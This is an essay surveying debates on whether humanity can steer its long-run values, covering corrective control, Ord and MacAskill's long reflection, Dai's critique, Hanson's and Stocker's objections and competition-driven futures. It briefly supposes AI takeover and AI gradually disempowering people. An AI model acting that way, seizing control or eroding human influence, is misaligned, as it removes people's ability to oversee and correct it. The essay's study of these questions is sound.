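# Whether Humanity Can Control Its Long-Run Values by Correcting Itself

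## What it would mean for humanity to control its values

Ideas of right and wrong have changed greatly over recorded history. Many large societies once accepted slavery, judicial torture and hereditary rule, and most people today would reject at least the first two. Reformers worked for some of these changes, but much of the rest happened without anyone deciding on it, as people moved to cities, took up new tools, lost wars or had fewer children. The question is whether humanity can gain lasting control over how its values change, by thinking together about what matters, limiting what people and their successors may do, and spotting bad changes early enough to slow them.

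Writers on this question disagree about facts, such as how strongly competition shapes societies, how often arguments change minds, and how artificial intelligence will affect both. They also disagree, often without noticing, about what "control" means. Someone can consistently believe that humanity has never had control in one sense and could easily have it in another, so these senses need to be distinguished before the evidence can be of much use.

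### Values, drift and selection

Values here are whatever people or institutions treat as good, right or worth pursuing, as shown in what they say and do. Moral drift is unchosen change in widely held values, whether it makes them better or worse.

One source of drift is selection, in which values spread because the people who hold them survive, grow or win more often. This can happen without anyone intending it or changing their mind. The essay *The future of values* points out that even if parents could design children who shared their values exactly, humanity's values would still shift, because some parents would have more children than others. For example, imagine that half of all couples hold one set of values and have two children each, while the other half hold another set and have three. If everyone marries within their own group and every child adopts its parents' values, the second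 group will outnumber the first by about 58 to 1 after ten generations.

People can also try to hold values in place. Self-binding means deliberately limiting one's own or one's successors' later choices, as a constitution or treaty does. A later assembly can usually undo such limits, with effort. Value lock-in is more drastic. It is an event after which powerful actors are very unlikely to adopt values outside a much narrower range than before.

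### Three senses of control

Outcome control is the power of people at one time to decide which values people hold later. Open choice means that each generation can still choose its own values. Corrective control is the ability to notice a change in values, judge it, and slow or reverse it if it turns out to be bad.

Suppose a society has just abolished slavery. With outcome control, its members could guarantee that no later society ever brings slavery back. If they cared only about open choice, they would leave their successors free to decide the matter again, even wrongly. With corrective control, they and their successors could notice forced labour returning under another name and stop it, but they could not guarantee that slavery would never return.

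Outcome control is very demanding. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi notes that choosing the future would take far better coordination and a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, and leaves open whether anyone could ever know enough. Outcome control is also less democratic than the phrase "humanity chooses" suggests, because the group that chooses might be small. In one of Assadi's examples, a civilization is run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all human work at least as well as people, and the AGI systems' goals never change. This would count as humanity choosing its future as long as "some group of humans at one point" had decided what those goals should be.

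In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that each generation has some power over its successors and limits the power of its predecessors by rebelling against tradition and altering the world it inherited. If one age acquired, through eugenics and a perfected psychology of education, the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be weaker, however wonderful the machines they inherited. That age would probably also have rejected its ancestors' traditions more completely than any other, so it would dominate both earlier and later generations. Within it, a few hundred people would decide for billions upon billions of others.

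In *On the abolition of man* (2024), Joe Carlsmith argues that Lewis misunderstands freedom. He imagines choosing whether to create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Whoever he creates will get a powerful machine. Carlsmith picks Bob, knowing that Bob will use the machine to make joy. This choice does not rewire the brain of anyone who already exists. Bob can think for as long as he likes, nobody coerces him, and he chooses joy because he loves it. His values have a cause, but so do everyone's, and it makes no difference to his freedom whether the cause was another person or blind nature. Carlsmith rejects the idea of a "limited budget of freedom" that a creator's choice would reduce. He adds that young children have no settled values for their parents simply to respect. Every generation shapes the next whether it wants to or not, so open choice cannot mean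 an absence of influence.

This is a good answer to the charge of slavery, but it does not remove the conflict between outcome control and open choice. Every generation may be free to act on its own reasons, but not every generation can settle which values hold in the year 3000. If people in 2100 have really settled the matter, people in 2500 cannot settle it differently. Those later people might be happy, and free in Carlsmith's sense, and still have no say in this. Carlsmith grants something close to this, noting that even if a worldwide democratic process chose the values of the future, the voters of one generation would be vastly outnumbered by the people whose values they were choosing.

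Corrective control also faces this conflict, though in a milder form. Slowing a change that younger people welcome limits their open choice, but leaving them entirely free means accepting that they may abolish the institutions that do the correcting. William MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, illustrates the difficulty. It proposes that society should aim for a good waystation and put off choosing a destination. MacAskill's provisional list of what such a waystation needs includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, cultivating people's ability to reflect on their values, and making these arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The last item is self-binding and involves a small amount of outcome control, because somebody has decided on behalf of later people that the ability to choose should last. It is hard to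 see how any plan for keeping choice open could avoid this.

### Whether there was ever control to lose

Writers on AI risk often warn that humanity could lose control of its future. Ben Garfinkel, in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, asks in what sense humanity has ever had control. Over the past ten thousand years, no one decided that farming would displace foraging, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would harden. No one really chose the modern world either, or understood it as it emerged. Garfinkel concludes that as long as competition stays strong or random drift stays substantial, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". He allows in a footnote that particular groups, such as the early Christians, have sometimes had a large and fairly lasting influence.

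This is persuasive as a claim about outcome control, but it does not count against corrective control. People who never chose the overall course of their values may still have noticed and reversed particular changes.

Garfinkel then replaces the vague worry with three narrower ones. If things go badly with AI, even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control for the first time, by coordinating strongly and then locking some things in. He illustrates the difference between personal and long-run control with the film *The Matrix*, whose characters live inside a simulation. They may have almost as much say over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less say over their own lives. He also notes that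 missing the chance to take control is a loss only if the generation that took it would have chosen something better than the default. One commenter replied that AI threatens the *potential* for control, which humanity could lose without ever having used it. A bolder version of this argument in the same thread is that AI will take control one way or another, so the transition to AI would be humanity's first and last opportunity to have a say.

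The most useful part of the discussion is an exchange about what counts as losing control. A commenter argued that AI, even if it killed no one, would open up futures that people today would endorse much less than whatever future humans would otherwise decide on, and that this felt like a loss of control. Garfinkel accepted the prediction but not the conclusion. He replied that agriculture also opened up futures that hunter-gatherers would have hated, and that they had not been in control beforehand. He wrote that whether the outcome will be worse is a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. The commenter agreed and traced the confusion to having read "humanity" as the people alive now. On that reading, any future that present people would dislike looks like a loss of control, but it doesn't if "humanity" means the people of each period in turn.

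We therefore cannot tell whether later values were controlled by whether they look good, because people might drift into a wonderful future that nobody chose, and a dictator might deliberately choose a terrible one.

Participants in the same thread disagreed about how far values would drift if left alone. Garfinkel thinks they would not drift arbitrarily far, because human biology biases people strongly towards certain values, a bias that AI systems need not share. He also thinks technology and economic change have mattered much more than random drift. He guesses, from intuition rather than measurement, that without them the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. Another participant pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common over the centuries in India than in southern China, although their climates and crops are fairly similar.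 Garfinkel agreed and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. Accidents of culture can therefore last a long time, even if they explain less of the overall change in values than technology and economics do.

### What correction requires

If outcome control isn't achievable and open choice doesn't protect against drift, corrective control is the obvious thing to hope for. It has four requirements.

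People have to notice that their values are changing. This is harder than noticing a change in prices, because people who grow up with the new values don't remember the old ones.

People who examine and change their values need a standard to judge the change by, and it has to come from outside the values they are examining. Lewis describes an extreme case, the "Conditioners", who can produce any conscience they like in their successors. They cannot use conscience to decide which one to produce. "Duty itself is up for trial," he writes; "it cannot also be the judge." Lewis's remedy is an objective moral law, which he calls the Tao. Those who doubt this remedy, as Carlsmith does, still have to choose a standard, and how to do so remains one of the hardest parts of the subject.

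People who notice and deplore a bad change in values can't correct it unless some institution can alter what people do or care about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a society might lose this ability even as people watch it happen. Economies, states and cultures serve human wants partly because people vote, strike and boycott, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. If AI made people unnecessary, both kinds of influence would weaken together. Companies that profited from replacing people could also spend their growing wealth on shaping the policies and public opinion that might have restrained them.

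Finally, correction has to be quick enough to keep up with changes in values and durable enough to outlast the people who began it. Durability is a problem because, as Assadi observes, one major reason values change is that people die and their successors often disagree with them. Those successors also staff the courts, schools and assemblies that are supposed to do the correcting.

In *The end of culture* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson arrives at a similar list from a different starting point. He argues that to steer culture on purpose, people must learn to track and manage cultural change, build governments that achieve the goals they are given, and change common values so that those governments aim at adaptation, meaning whatever helps a group survive and grow. These correspond fairly closely to noticing, means and standard. Hanson understandably considers the change of values the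 hardest. He wants people to adopt a new moral goal to stop their morals from drifting, but anyone who does not already share that goal may see adopting it as the kind of change they wanted to prevent.

### An illustration with numbers

A toy model helps to show how the four requirements interact. It is an illustration only, and its numbers are not estimates for any real society. Let *x* be the distance of a society's values from some fixed reference point, as if values lay along a single line. From one generation to the next,

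x(next) = (1 − c)x + b + random shock

The shocks average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of 1. The number *c* is the share of the gap that people close in each generation, and *b* is a steady push in one direction, such as selection might cause.

With no correction and no push (c = 0, b = 0), the variances of the shocks add, so the typical distance after *n* generations is the square root of *n*. The distance is 10 after 100 generations and 20 after 400, and it never stops growing.

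If people instead close a tenth of the gap each generation (c = 0.1), the variance settles at the value V where V = 0.81V + 1, which is about 5.3, so the typical distance levels off near 2.3. It gets most of the way there within ten generations. So even weak correction greatly limits purely random drift, as long as it continues. If people stopped correcting after 100 generations, the typical distance would rise above 10 after another 100.

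Correction works much less well against a steady push than against random drift. If b = 0.5 and c stays at 0.1, values end up fluctuating randomly around an average distance of b/c = 5 from the reference. Without correction, they would have drifted 50 away in 100 generations, so this is far better, but the average stays at 5 indefinitely, and nobody chose it. To reduce it to 1, people would have to close half the gap in every generation. The prospects for mild correction therefore depend a good deal on whether real moral drift is mostly noise or mostly push, and people who expect strong selection have reason to be more pessimistic.

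Late correction can make the gap swing back and forth instead of closing. Suppose each generation responds at full strength, but to the gap as it stood one generation earlier. Without shocks or pushes, a gap that starts at 1 runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, then returns to 1 and repeats the cycle forever.

All of this assumes that the reference stays fixed. If each generation judges its values by those same values, the measured error is always zero, so *x* wanders exactly as it did with c = 0, and everyone can sincerely report that nothing has gone wrong. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) gives some reason to take this case seriously. It models people as filtering new ideas for coherence with what they have already absorbed, with their existing goals and norms defining what counts as coherent. If this theoretical model is roughly right, a culture's standards tend to change along with the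 culture. If the reference moves only part of the way towards current values, those values drift more slowly, but still without limit. For example, if it moves a tenth of the way in each generation, while people close a tenth of the gap from their side, the typical distance after 100 generations is a little over 5 and still rising.

A fixed reference also has a drawback, because someone has to pick it. If one generation picks it and *c* is close to 1, corrective control becomes outcome control by that generation, and Lewis's objections to outcome control apply. In the model, *c* also combines deliberate correction with any other forces that pull values back. If Garfinkel is right about human biology, some of *c* is not deliberate, so a long stretch of stable values would not prove that anyone had been correcting them.

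### Five positions

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord propose, and place their hope in, a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity would work out what is of value before taking irreversible steps. Assadi takes seriously the possibility that competition will decide humanity's values instead, producing an "evolutionary future" that almost no one would have chosen. Hanson argues that modern culture is already drifting because selection no longer keeps its shared norms adaptive. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to gradually erode human influence over the economy, the state and culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario. On the remaining view, AI will let some actors fix values permanently, since AGI systems need not age or die and, as Assadi notes, their owners might reset them whenever their goals began to drift.

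## The case for steering by reflection and self-correction

Supporters of a long reflection believe humanity could steer its values if it did things in the right order. Toby Ord set out that order in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which are risks of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. He argued that humanity should first make the world safe from such catastrophes, then spend a long time working out what it wants, and only then take large-scale actions that it cannot undo.

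### Safety, then reflection, then action

Ord arrived at this sequence by asking what humanity would do if it could act as a single, well-coordinated agent. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it would put out the fires and fit alarms and sprinklers before deciding how to use its resources (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *#72*).

Safety here means keeping total risk low over the whole future. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If people instead cut that risk by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be just over 90%. Ord put the risk for the present century at about one in six. He therefore sees safety as the task of people alive now, and leaves the design of an ideal world to their successors. He told the Future of Life Institute that nobody has to discover the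 nature of goodness first, so long as people avoid the worlds that are clearly among the worst.

Supporters differ more than a thousandfold about how long the reflection should last. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed centuries or more. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects several larger figures, including "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. In one 2018 interview, William MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he mentioned a million years. These periods could be short compared with the future they would protect. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years would be the same share of its lifespan as seven hours of an eighty-year human life. MacAskill compares the reflection to the thinking a person does before committing to a career.

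The reason to wait is that confident, well-meaning people have often been wrong. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by one of MacAskill's colleagues, applies the point to space settlement. If people had settled other worlds a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming.

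Subtler mistakes could matter as much. The essay compares totalists, who judge a population by adding up everyone's welfare, with critical-level theorists, who first subtract a fixed threshold from each person's welfare. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a billion people each have a welfare of 1. A totalist scores this population at plus one billion, and a critical-level theorist scores it at minus one billion. If the critical-level theorist is right, a civilization that filled galaxies with barely happy people would make things worse with every person it added. The essay holds that this argument doesn't require an objective moral truth. Someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still expect to make a more beautiful garden by planning it first.

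In the passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord expects progress in most areas to continue during the period of reflection, which he likens to the Renaissance. People could act boldly without first answering every question, but they would need enough confidence in the broad direction before each step that could lock in a large part of the future. Ord's guiding principle is to lock in as little as possible. Some constraints would still be necessary to prevent extinction, which would close off every other option, but he suggests making them very hard to overturn, like constitutional provisions, rather than absolute.

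In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Arden Koehler asked Ord whether ten billion people reflecting together would look any different from politics. Ord agreed that public debate falls far short of what such a reflection would need. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, whereas current politics tends to settle wherever the powerful stop fighting. If some disagreements can't be resolved, he would aim for the best achievable compromise. He was somewhat comforted that hardly anyone is fighting over the ideal future yet, which leaves a quiet period for careful discussion. But he expected that this period might end in fierce fighting once people realised they could put their ideals into practice.

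### Aiming for a waystation

MacAskill's more recent essay for Forethought proposes a broader goal, viatopia, of which the long reflection is one possible form. Viatopia is a waystation, a society already heading for a near-best future even if nobody in it can yet describe that future. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way to walk, and a teenager with no career in mind can still benefit from a good education.

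MacAskill describes what such a society would need by borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, who called things that rational people want, whatever else they want, "primary goods". The equivalents for a whole society might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society to steer, including open options, a habit of reflection, stability, debates in which better arguments win over time, and ways of making decisions that help people get as much as possible of what they value.

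MacAskill contrasts this approach with two older ones. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it. He thinks their record is dreadful, because each generation's ideal has looked obviously wrong to its descendants. Other reformers, following what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and Kevin Kelly called protopianism, distrust grand designs and fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill has more sympathy for them, but he thinks the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, will bring too many huge problems at once. People will have to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser, and a rule of fixing urgent problems gives them no way to rank the two.

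Nobody knows what a near-best future is, so nobody can check directly whether a society is on track for one. The proposal therefore depends entirely on MacAskill's conditions. The primary goods are not enough, because a rich, peaceful and technically brilliant society could pursue a terrible aim very effectively. The proposal must also rely on the conditions for steering, above all the hope that better arguments will win.

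In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill compares viatopia to the work of the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a process of deliberation that left room for experiment. He wants power to be widely spread, since people reflect well partly because others, especially equals, push back, and a supreme ruler would hear little pushback. The people who reach such positions have also tended to be cruel. Some of those who worry about existential risk still favour concentrated power, because a single strong actor might get everyone through a dangerous period. MacAskill doesn't think this view is crazy, but he thinks any single actor would probably have the wrong moral outlook, even after reflecting on it. If so, concentrating power to reach safety quickly might undermine the reflection that safety was meant to allow.

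### Why more time may not be enough

Wei Dai (2026) argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that the phrase "long reflection" wrongly suggests that humanity's main handicap is lack of time, as if people could think for longer, or build loyal AI systems to think for them, and then reshape the world. Dai thinks people are currently too flawed to build powerful AI safely, oversee it, or serve as the model for its values, and that fixing those flaws would take a long process that might fail.

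The post lists eight human flaws. Several concern competence. People have no workable moral theory, since judging acts by their results, by rules or by the actor's character all have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and badly overrate their ability at both. They also don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know, even in principle, how to get better at it. Other flaws concern motives. Morality in practice is partly a competition for status, and in most places it penalises careful thought. People want power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense, yet they seldom discuss this when planning for the long-term future. Flattery, hero worship and clever but mistaken arguments easily mislead them. People also don't see how these problems interlock, so they put too much faith in partial remedies, such as making AI obedient or getting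 the right people to win the AI race.

Dai chose these flaws because they look hard to fix even with help from AI or enhanced intelligence. They also make one another worse. For example, someone who overrates their own philosophy will conclude too soon that the reflection is finished. If status goes to those who sound certain, few people will want to correct them.

Commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* contested parts of the list. Dai had cited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, as a case of people trying to do the most good while assuming that they were competent to judge how. One commenter thought FTX looked more like fraud and bad incentives. The same person defended the low status of philosophising, arguing that societies may need most people to get on with practical work, and that status is what motivates many people to do anything at all. The commenter also suggested that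 deference to institutions that publish mediocre work may help to hold a society together, and considered the real bottleneck to be poor large-scale coordination, which Dai mentions only in passing. It is fair to put coordination first, because a world that can't coordinate can't protect a process of correction, however much its philosophy improves.

Dai's main reason for hope is that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress on these issues over a very long period". If people preserve the conditions in which this happened, and give nobody the power to derail it permanently, perhaps it will continue. This is a reasonable bet, but a weaker one because people don't know why the progress happened, and so don't know which conditions to preserve.

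Commenters offer two possible explanations for moral improvement. One suggests that ideas spread gradually through a network of people with different blind spots, who point out each other's errors. Another thinks technology changed the incentives, because machines made slaves less useful to the rich and television gave public figures a reason to look kind. This commenter considers the improvement shallow, citing people who condemn cruelty to animals but still pay for it.

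The two explanations call for different precautions. If the network caused moral progress, people should protect variety and open criticism. If incentives caused it, that progress could reverse as soon as cruelty became profitable again, even among people who argued freely about it. Both explanations may be partly true, and nobody in the thread produced evidence that would distinguish between them.

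### Whether safety comes before or after correction

Ord replied to Dai in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He agreed with so much of the post that he would endorse both ideas "and see them as parts of the same thing". He reads Dai's list as describing abilities people would need to gain moral knowledge, so he considers improving them part of the long reflection. He would add scientific knowledge about what is achievable and what drawbacks each route would have.

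He also said he wants the reflection to continue the messy process by which people have improved their morals for thousands of years, through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. This may surprise readers of the 2018 interviews, which featured ten billion debaters. He thinks there are probably better ways to run the process, but he is wary of giving it a formal structure, which might leave people stuck. Ideally, he would let it run for thousands of years, and he has calculated that humanity could take up to millions of years before the delay used up an appreciable fraction of its future.

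Dai was surprised to find so much agreement, because *The Precipice* had seemed much more optimistic. Ord replied that he hadn't explicitly thought about many of the listed flaws when he wrote it. He still wasn't fully convinced, and said he wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement.

Their remaining disagreement is about order. Ord puts safety first, while Dai thinks people can have real safety only once the correction is largely complete. Even if people removed every other danger, their own flaws could lead them in the early stages to values they would never abandon, or they might end the process too soon out of shared overconfidence. Either mistake could destroy humanity's potential as surely as a war. Ord accepts that there may be such traps, and that "first eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification, but he expects most traps to close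 slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them along the way.

Ord is right that slow traps leave more time to escape, but people also miss slow changes most easily, particularly if their standards change at the same pace. One commenter raised a difficulty for Dai's position by asking how anyone will know when humans are safe. The people who certify that the correction is complete will have just undergone it themselves. It may be best to drop the idea of a sharp boundary and work on safety and correction together, with each making the other a little easier, an approach both writers could probably accept.

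Dai also asked whether the long reflection was meant to come before or after superintelligence. Ord said before, and thought MacAskill had meant the same. Ord considers building superintelligence dangerous and sees no need to take that risk before the reflection. In an ideally managed world, he thinks, people would develop many narrower and safer tools to help them think, like Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematical software Mathematica. Dai also places the Long Self-Correction before superintelligence, because he thinks people with these flaws shouldn't be trying to build it.

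MacAskill's position is less clear. In the 2018 interviews that MichaelA quotes, he describes a world with vastly more intelligence than today's, in which people have already learned to control the AI systems that run the economy. Those systems would do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while humans kept the final judgement, at least at first. MacAskill thought it would be reckless simply to tell such machines to work out what is right and do it. Viatopia is likewise a vision for what follows superintelligence, and he writes in his essay that the transition has already begun. If it has, Ord's order requires people to hold back a technology that is already coming. In his 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill opposed halting new training runs now but favoured slowing down once AI begins to automate AI research.

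### The trouble with a formal pause

Robin Hanson criticized the long reflection in 2021, arguing that its supporters badly underestimate how common irreversible change is. People's small choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says such a regime would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a static world devoted to discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

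Ord told Dai that it was a straw man to say he and MacAskill wanted to ban all new technology until the reflection was over, which neither had ever proposed. Their delay would cover only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. People could take even those steps once they were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or once they had found a safer version.

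This is a good reply to the charge that the world would stand still, though it leaves some of Hanson's argument in place. The line between radical and ordinary steps is not obvious. *The Precipice* counts genetic improvements to human biology among the potentially irreversible actions, and a worldwide limit on those would restrict private medical decisions. More importantly, if ordinary change continues, the small choices Hanson describes will keep piling up, and people's values will drift with them. Ord's reflection avoids a world regime by allowing this drift to continue in the meantime.

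Felix Stocker doubts that humanity could reach such a period. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), he argues that preparing for the reflection would require making the decisions it was supposed to consider. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might take a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill has suggested that the people reflecting might have enhanced their minds, but whether humans should do so is one of the main questions they would need to ask. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Long reflection* concludes more generally that there is often a trade-off between safety and keeping options open, so treating them as separate stages may make little sense.

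Ord would limit the damage by keeping binding international rules to the minimum needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. This would reduce Stocker's problem but not remove it. The safety stage would also be part of the moral argument, because people would be choosing which constraints to accept before reflecting much on any of them.

Keeping the reflection going would be hard too. Stocker points out that a country might gain enormously by being the first to explore the galaxy while the others were still reflecting. Suppose that each of 200 governments independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting in any century. The chance that none defects is about 82% over a century, 14% over a thousand years, and two in a billion over ten thousand years. These figures are invented, but a very long voluntary pause doesn't look safe at any plausible level of loyalty.

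Stocker goes further, arguing that everyone would foresee the collapse and so have even more reason to defect. This follows only if a government values getting ahead more than a completed reflection. If it values the reflection more, it does best to wait as long as it expects the others to wait, so either trust or distrust can become self-fulfilling. Stocker also expects that only authoritarian institutions could hold people to the plan, and he doubts that the plan would be fair to them. Over 10,000 years, some 500 generations would give up benefits for people further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are.

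Defenders could answer by proposing a much shorter reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that nobody is going to freeze progress for 1,000 years, and reports that Ord never meant his idea as an exact proposal. It argues that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. A pause of a few years would require far less of governments and put no burden on 500 generations. Stocker had considered a computerised shortcut and thought that building the machine would raise the same difficulties, because people could set themselves on a bad path while they built it. The proposal also assumes that what humanity lacks is thought, which Dai denies. If people are vain and easy to manipulate, receiving a thousand years' worth of arguments in a few years could make them worse at the job they would still have, deciding which arguments to believe.

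### The trouble with carrying on untidily

If Ord's continuing process needs no world government and no start date, much of what Hanson and Stocker say no longer applies to it. It still needs some protection, because a government that builds superintelligence early or sends settlers to other stars could end everyone else's deliberation. The problem of defection therefore remains, though it is narrower. Milder objections about the quality of the thinking still apply in full.

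Stocker questions whether philosophers would do better work if they were isolated from historical events. Thucydides wanted to write a work of lasting value, and he did it by writing about a war he had lived through. But Aristotle's circumstances led him to excuse slavery, which his society relied on, and people in a long reflection might excuse whatever theirs relied on. Stocker asks whether people who had reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems could fairly judge what those systems were owed. An untidy process may handle this problem better than a single organised one because it contains many societies with different things to excuse. This advantage would shrink if those societies all came to depend on the same practice.

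He also suspects that there is no single answer. Following Isaiah Berlin, he argues that good ways of life can be incompatible, as those of Athens and Sparta were. This is a separate question from whether careful people would agree, but supporters have planned for disagreement. MacAskill has suggested a compromise besides Ord's, in which parts of a vast civilization could devote themselves to art and ordinary flourishing while others pursued pure bliss. People could still correct mistakes under such a compromise, even though they would have given up on finding one purpose for humanity.

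Another worry is that thought alone can't tell people what they would value in unfamiliar conditions. One commenter on Dai's post describes a student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and finds in her first month of work that she hates it. A civilization that turned the universe into whatever it thought it valued might have nobody left to notice the mistake. The commenter would have humanity take small steps, see what happens and deliberate again, and never pursue any one set of values too hard. People could begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. The commenter also considered tying future decisions to the values of 2026, as a guard against some later mania, but saw that earlier civilizations doing the same would have locked in the obedience of wives.

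The least demanding version of the hopeful view comes from the same thread. On this view, societies learn by trial and error and will correct themselves by default, as long as their mistakes stay small and slow enough to survive. People would not need to repair human nature or schedule a period of reflection. They would only need to prevent the few mistakes they could never reverse, most obviously an AI takeover. This makes steering sound achievable, and it fits corrective control better than proposals that end in a final answer. But it relies on people recognising an irreversible mistake before they make it, which they can't learn to do by trial and error.

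Lukas Gloor made a similar objection in an older article, which MichaelA quotes at length, criticising those who would leave moral questions to wiser descendants. He argues that if careful, modest and compassionate people end up in charge of the future, most of the terrible outcomes will already have been avoided. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events pass a point of no return by accident and such people never get control. A plan to reflect later therefore helps most in futures that have already avoided most of the terrible outcomes. Gloor still grants some value to keeping options open, since later people will know more. But the objection applies to Ord's untidy process as much as to a formal pause, because both depend on people who want to reflect still having the power to act on their conclusions.

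## The case that competition decides which values survive

People who want to reflect on their values can lose the power to act on them, even without a coup or accident, if someone else grows a little faster. If one people spends a tenth of its income on festivals and philosophy while its neighbour spends that tenth on farms and soldiers, the neighbour will probably hold most of the land eventually, unless the first gives up its festivals to keep pace. The festivals disappear in both cases, even if everyone on both sides would have liked to keep them.

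In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith states the worry in general terms. Power wins competitions, and power is different from goodness, so anyone who gives up some goodness for more power becomes more likely to win.

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. His definition excludes competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as a market or an election, and compromises that disappoint everyone only a little. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that the test is what people would have chosen beforehand. Asking people afterwards would be too easy a test, because most arrangements work better when the people in them approve, so whoever lives in the future will probably find it reasonable.

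### How farmers replaced foragers

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could get more food from a given area than foragers could, so their communities grew. When they ran short of land, they fought foragers for more, and they tended to win because they outnumbered them. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming.

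Yet early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, according to work by Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert that Assadi cites. Farming produced more food, but the extra food supported more people instead of feeding each person better. If a valley can feed 100 foragers well or 1,000 farmers badly, every farmer is worse off than every forager, but the farmers have ten times as many people in a fight.

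Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided that humanity should farm. A family whose neighbours already farmed may have had good reason to start too, and Stone Age people had no way to decide together, across whole continents, to stop farming.

The evidence for this account is indirect. Assadi calls it a plausible reading of genetic data on how farming spread through Europe, and he admits in the interview that no reluctant farmer left a written account. The example suggests that a way of life can spread across the world for thousands of years while making the people who live it worse off. It doesn't show that unchosen change ends badly, since most people alive today are richer and live longer than nearly all their ancestors, including foragers.

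### Bostrom's two futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied the same reasoning to minds that run on computers. He thinks the fact that evolution produced consciousness and culture is weak evidence that it will go on producing good things. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to wonder about evolution's record would be living on a planet where life survived.

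He describes two ways the future could go wrong even as life keeps getting more complex. In the first, people make digital copies of their brains, known as uploads, and the uploads hire specialised modules to handle arithmetic, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. The result could be a rich and brilliant society with nobody conscious in it. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, art and sport no longer help anyone to survive, so they give way to drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

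Bostrom doubts that much play and art would survive as display. A peacock's tail is useful as a signal because only a healthy peacock can sustain one, and human wit may work similarly. But animals display largely to attract mates, and uploads could simply copy themselves. Auditors might also certify a mind's abilities with fewer resources than any performance would take, just as lenders today look at bank statements and ignore Rolex watches. And some displays that consume resources, such as gang violence, are worthless in themselves.

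One objection is that few people today try to have as many descendants as possible. A man who did would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Bostrom answers that human desires are out of balance with present conditions, and that this needn't last. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, which was possible because people want few children and take years to raise them. Neither limit need apply to uploads, which could double their numbers in days. Even if a civilization spread in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, while its population could grow exponentially. Without limits on copying, incomes would therefore fall towards subsistence.

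Bostrom doesn't predict either future, but he argues that if competition does lead there, individuals can't prevent it by opting out. A society couldn't simply stop ruthless types from appearing either, because some people would already be willing to copy themselves and give up leisure, and new types could emerge whenever minds learned or recombined. Preventing new types from emerging might require a static society in which nobody experimented with anything.

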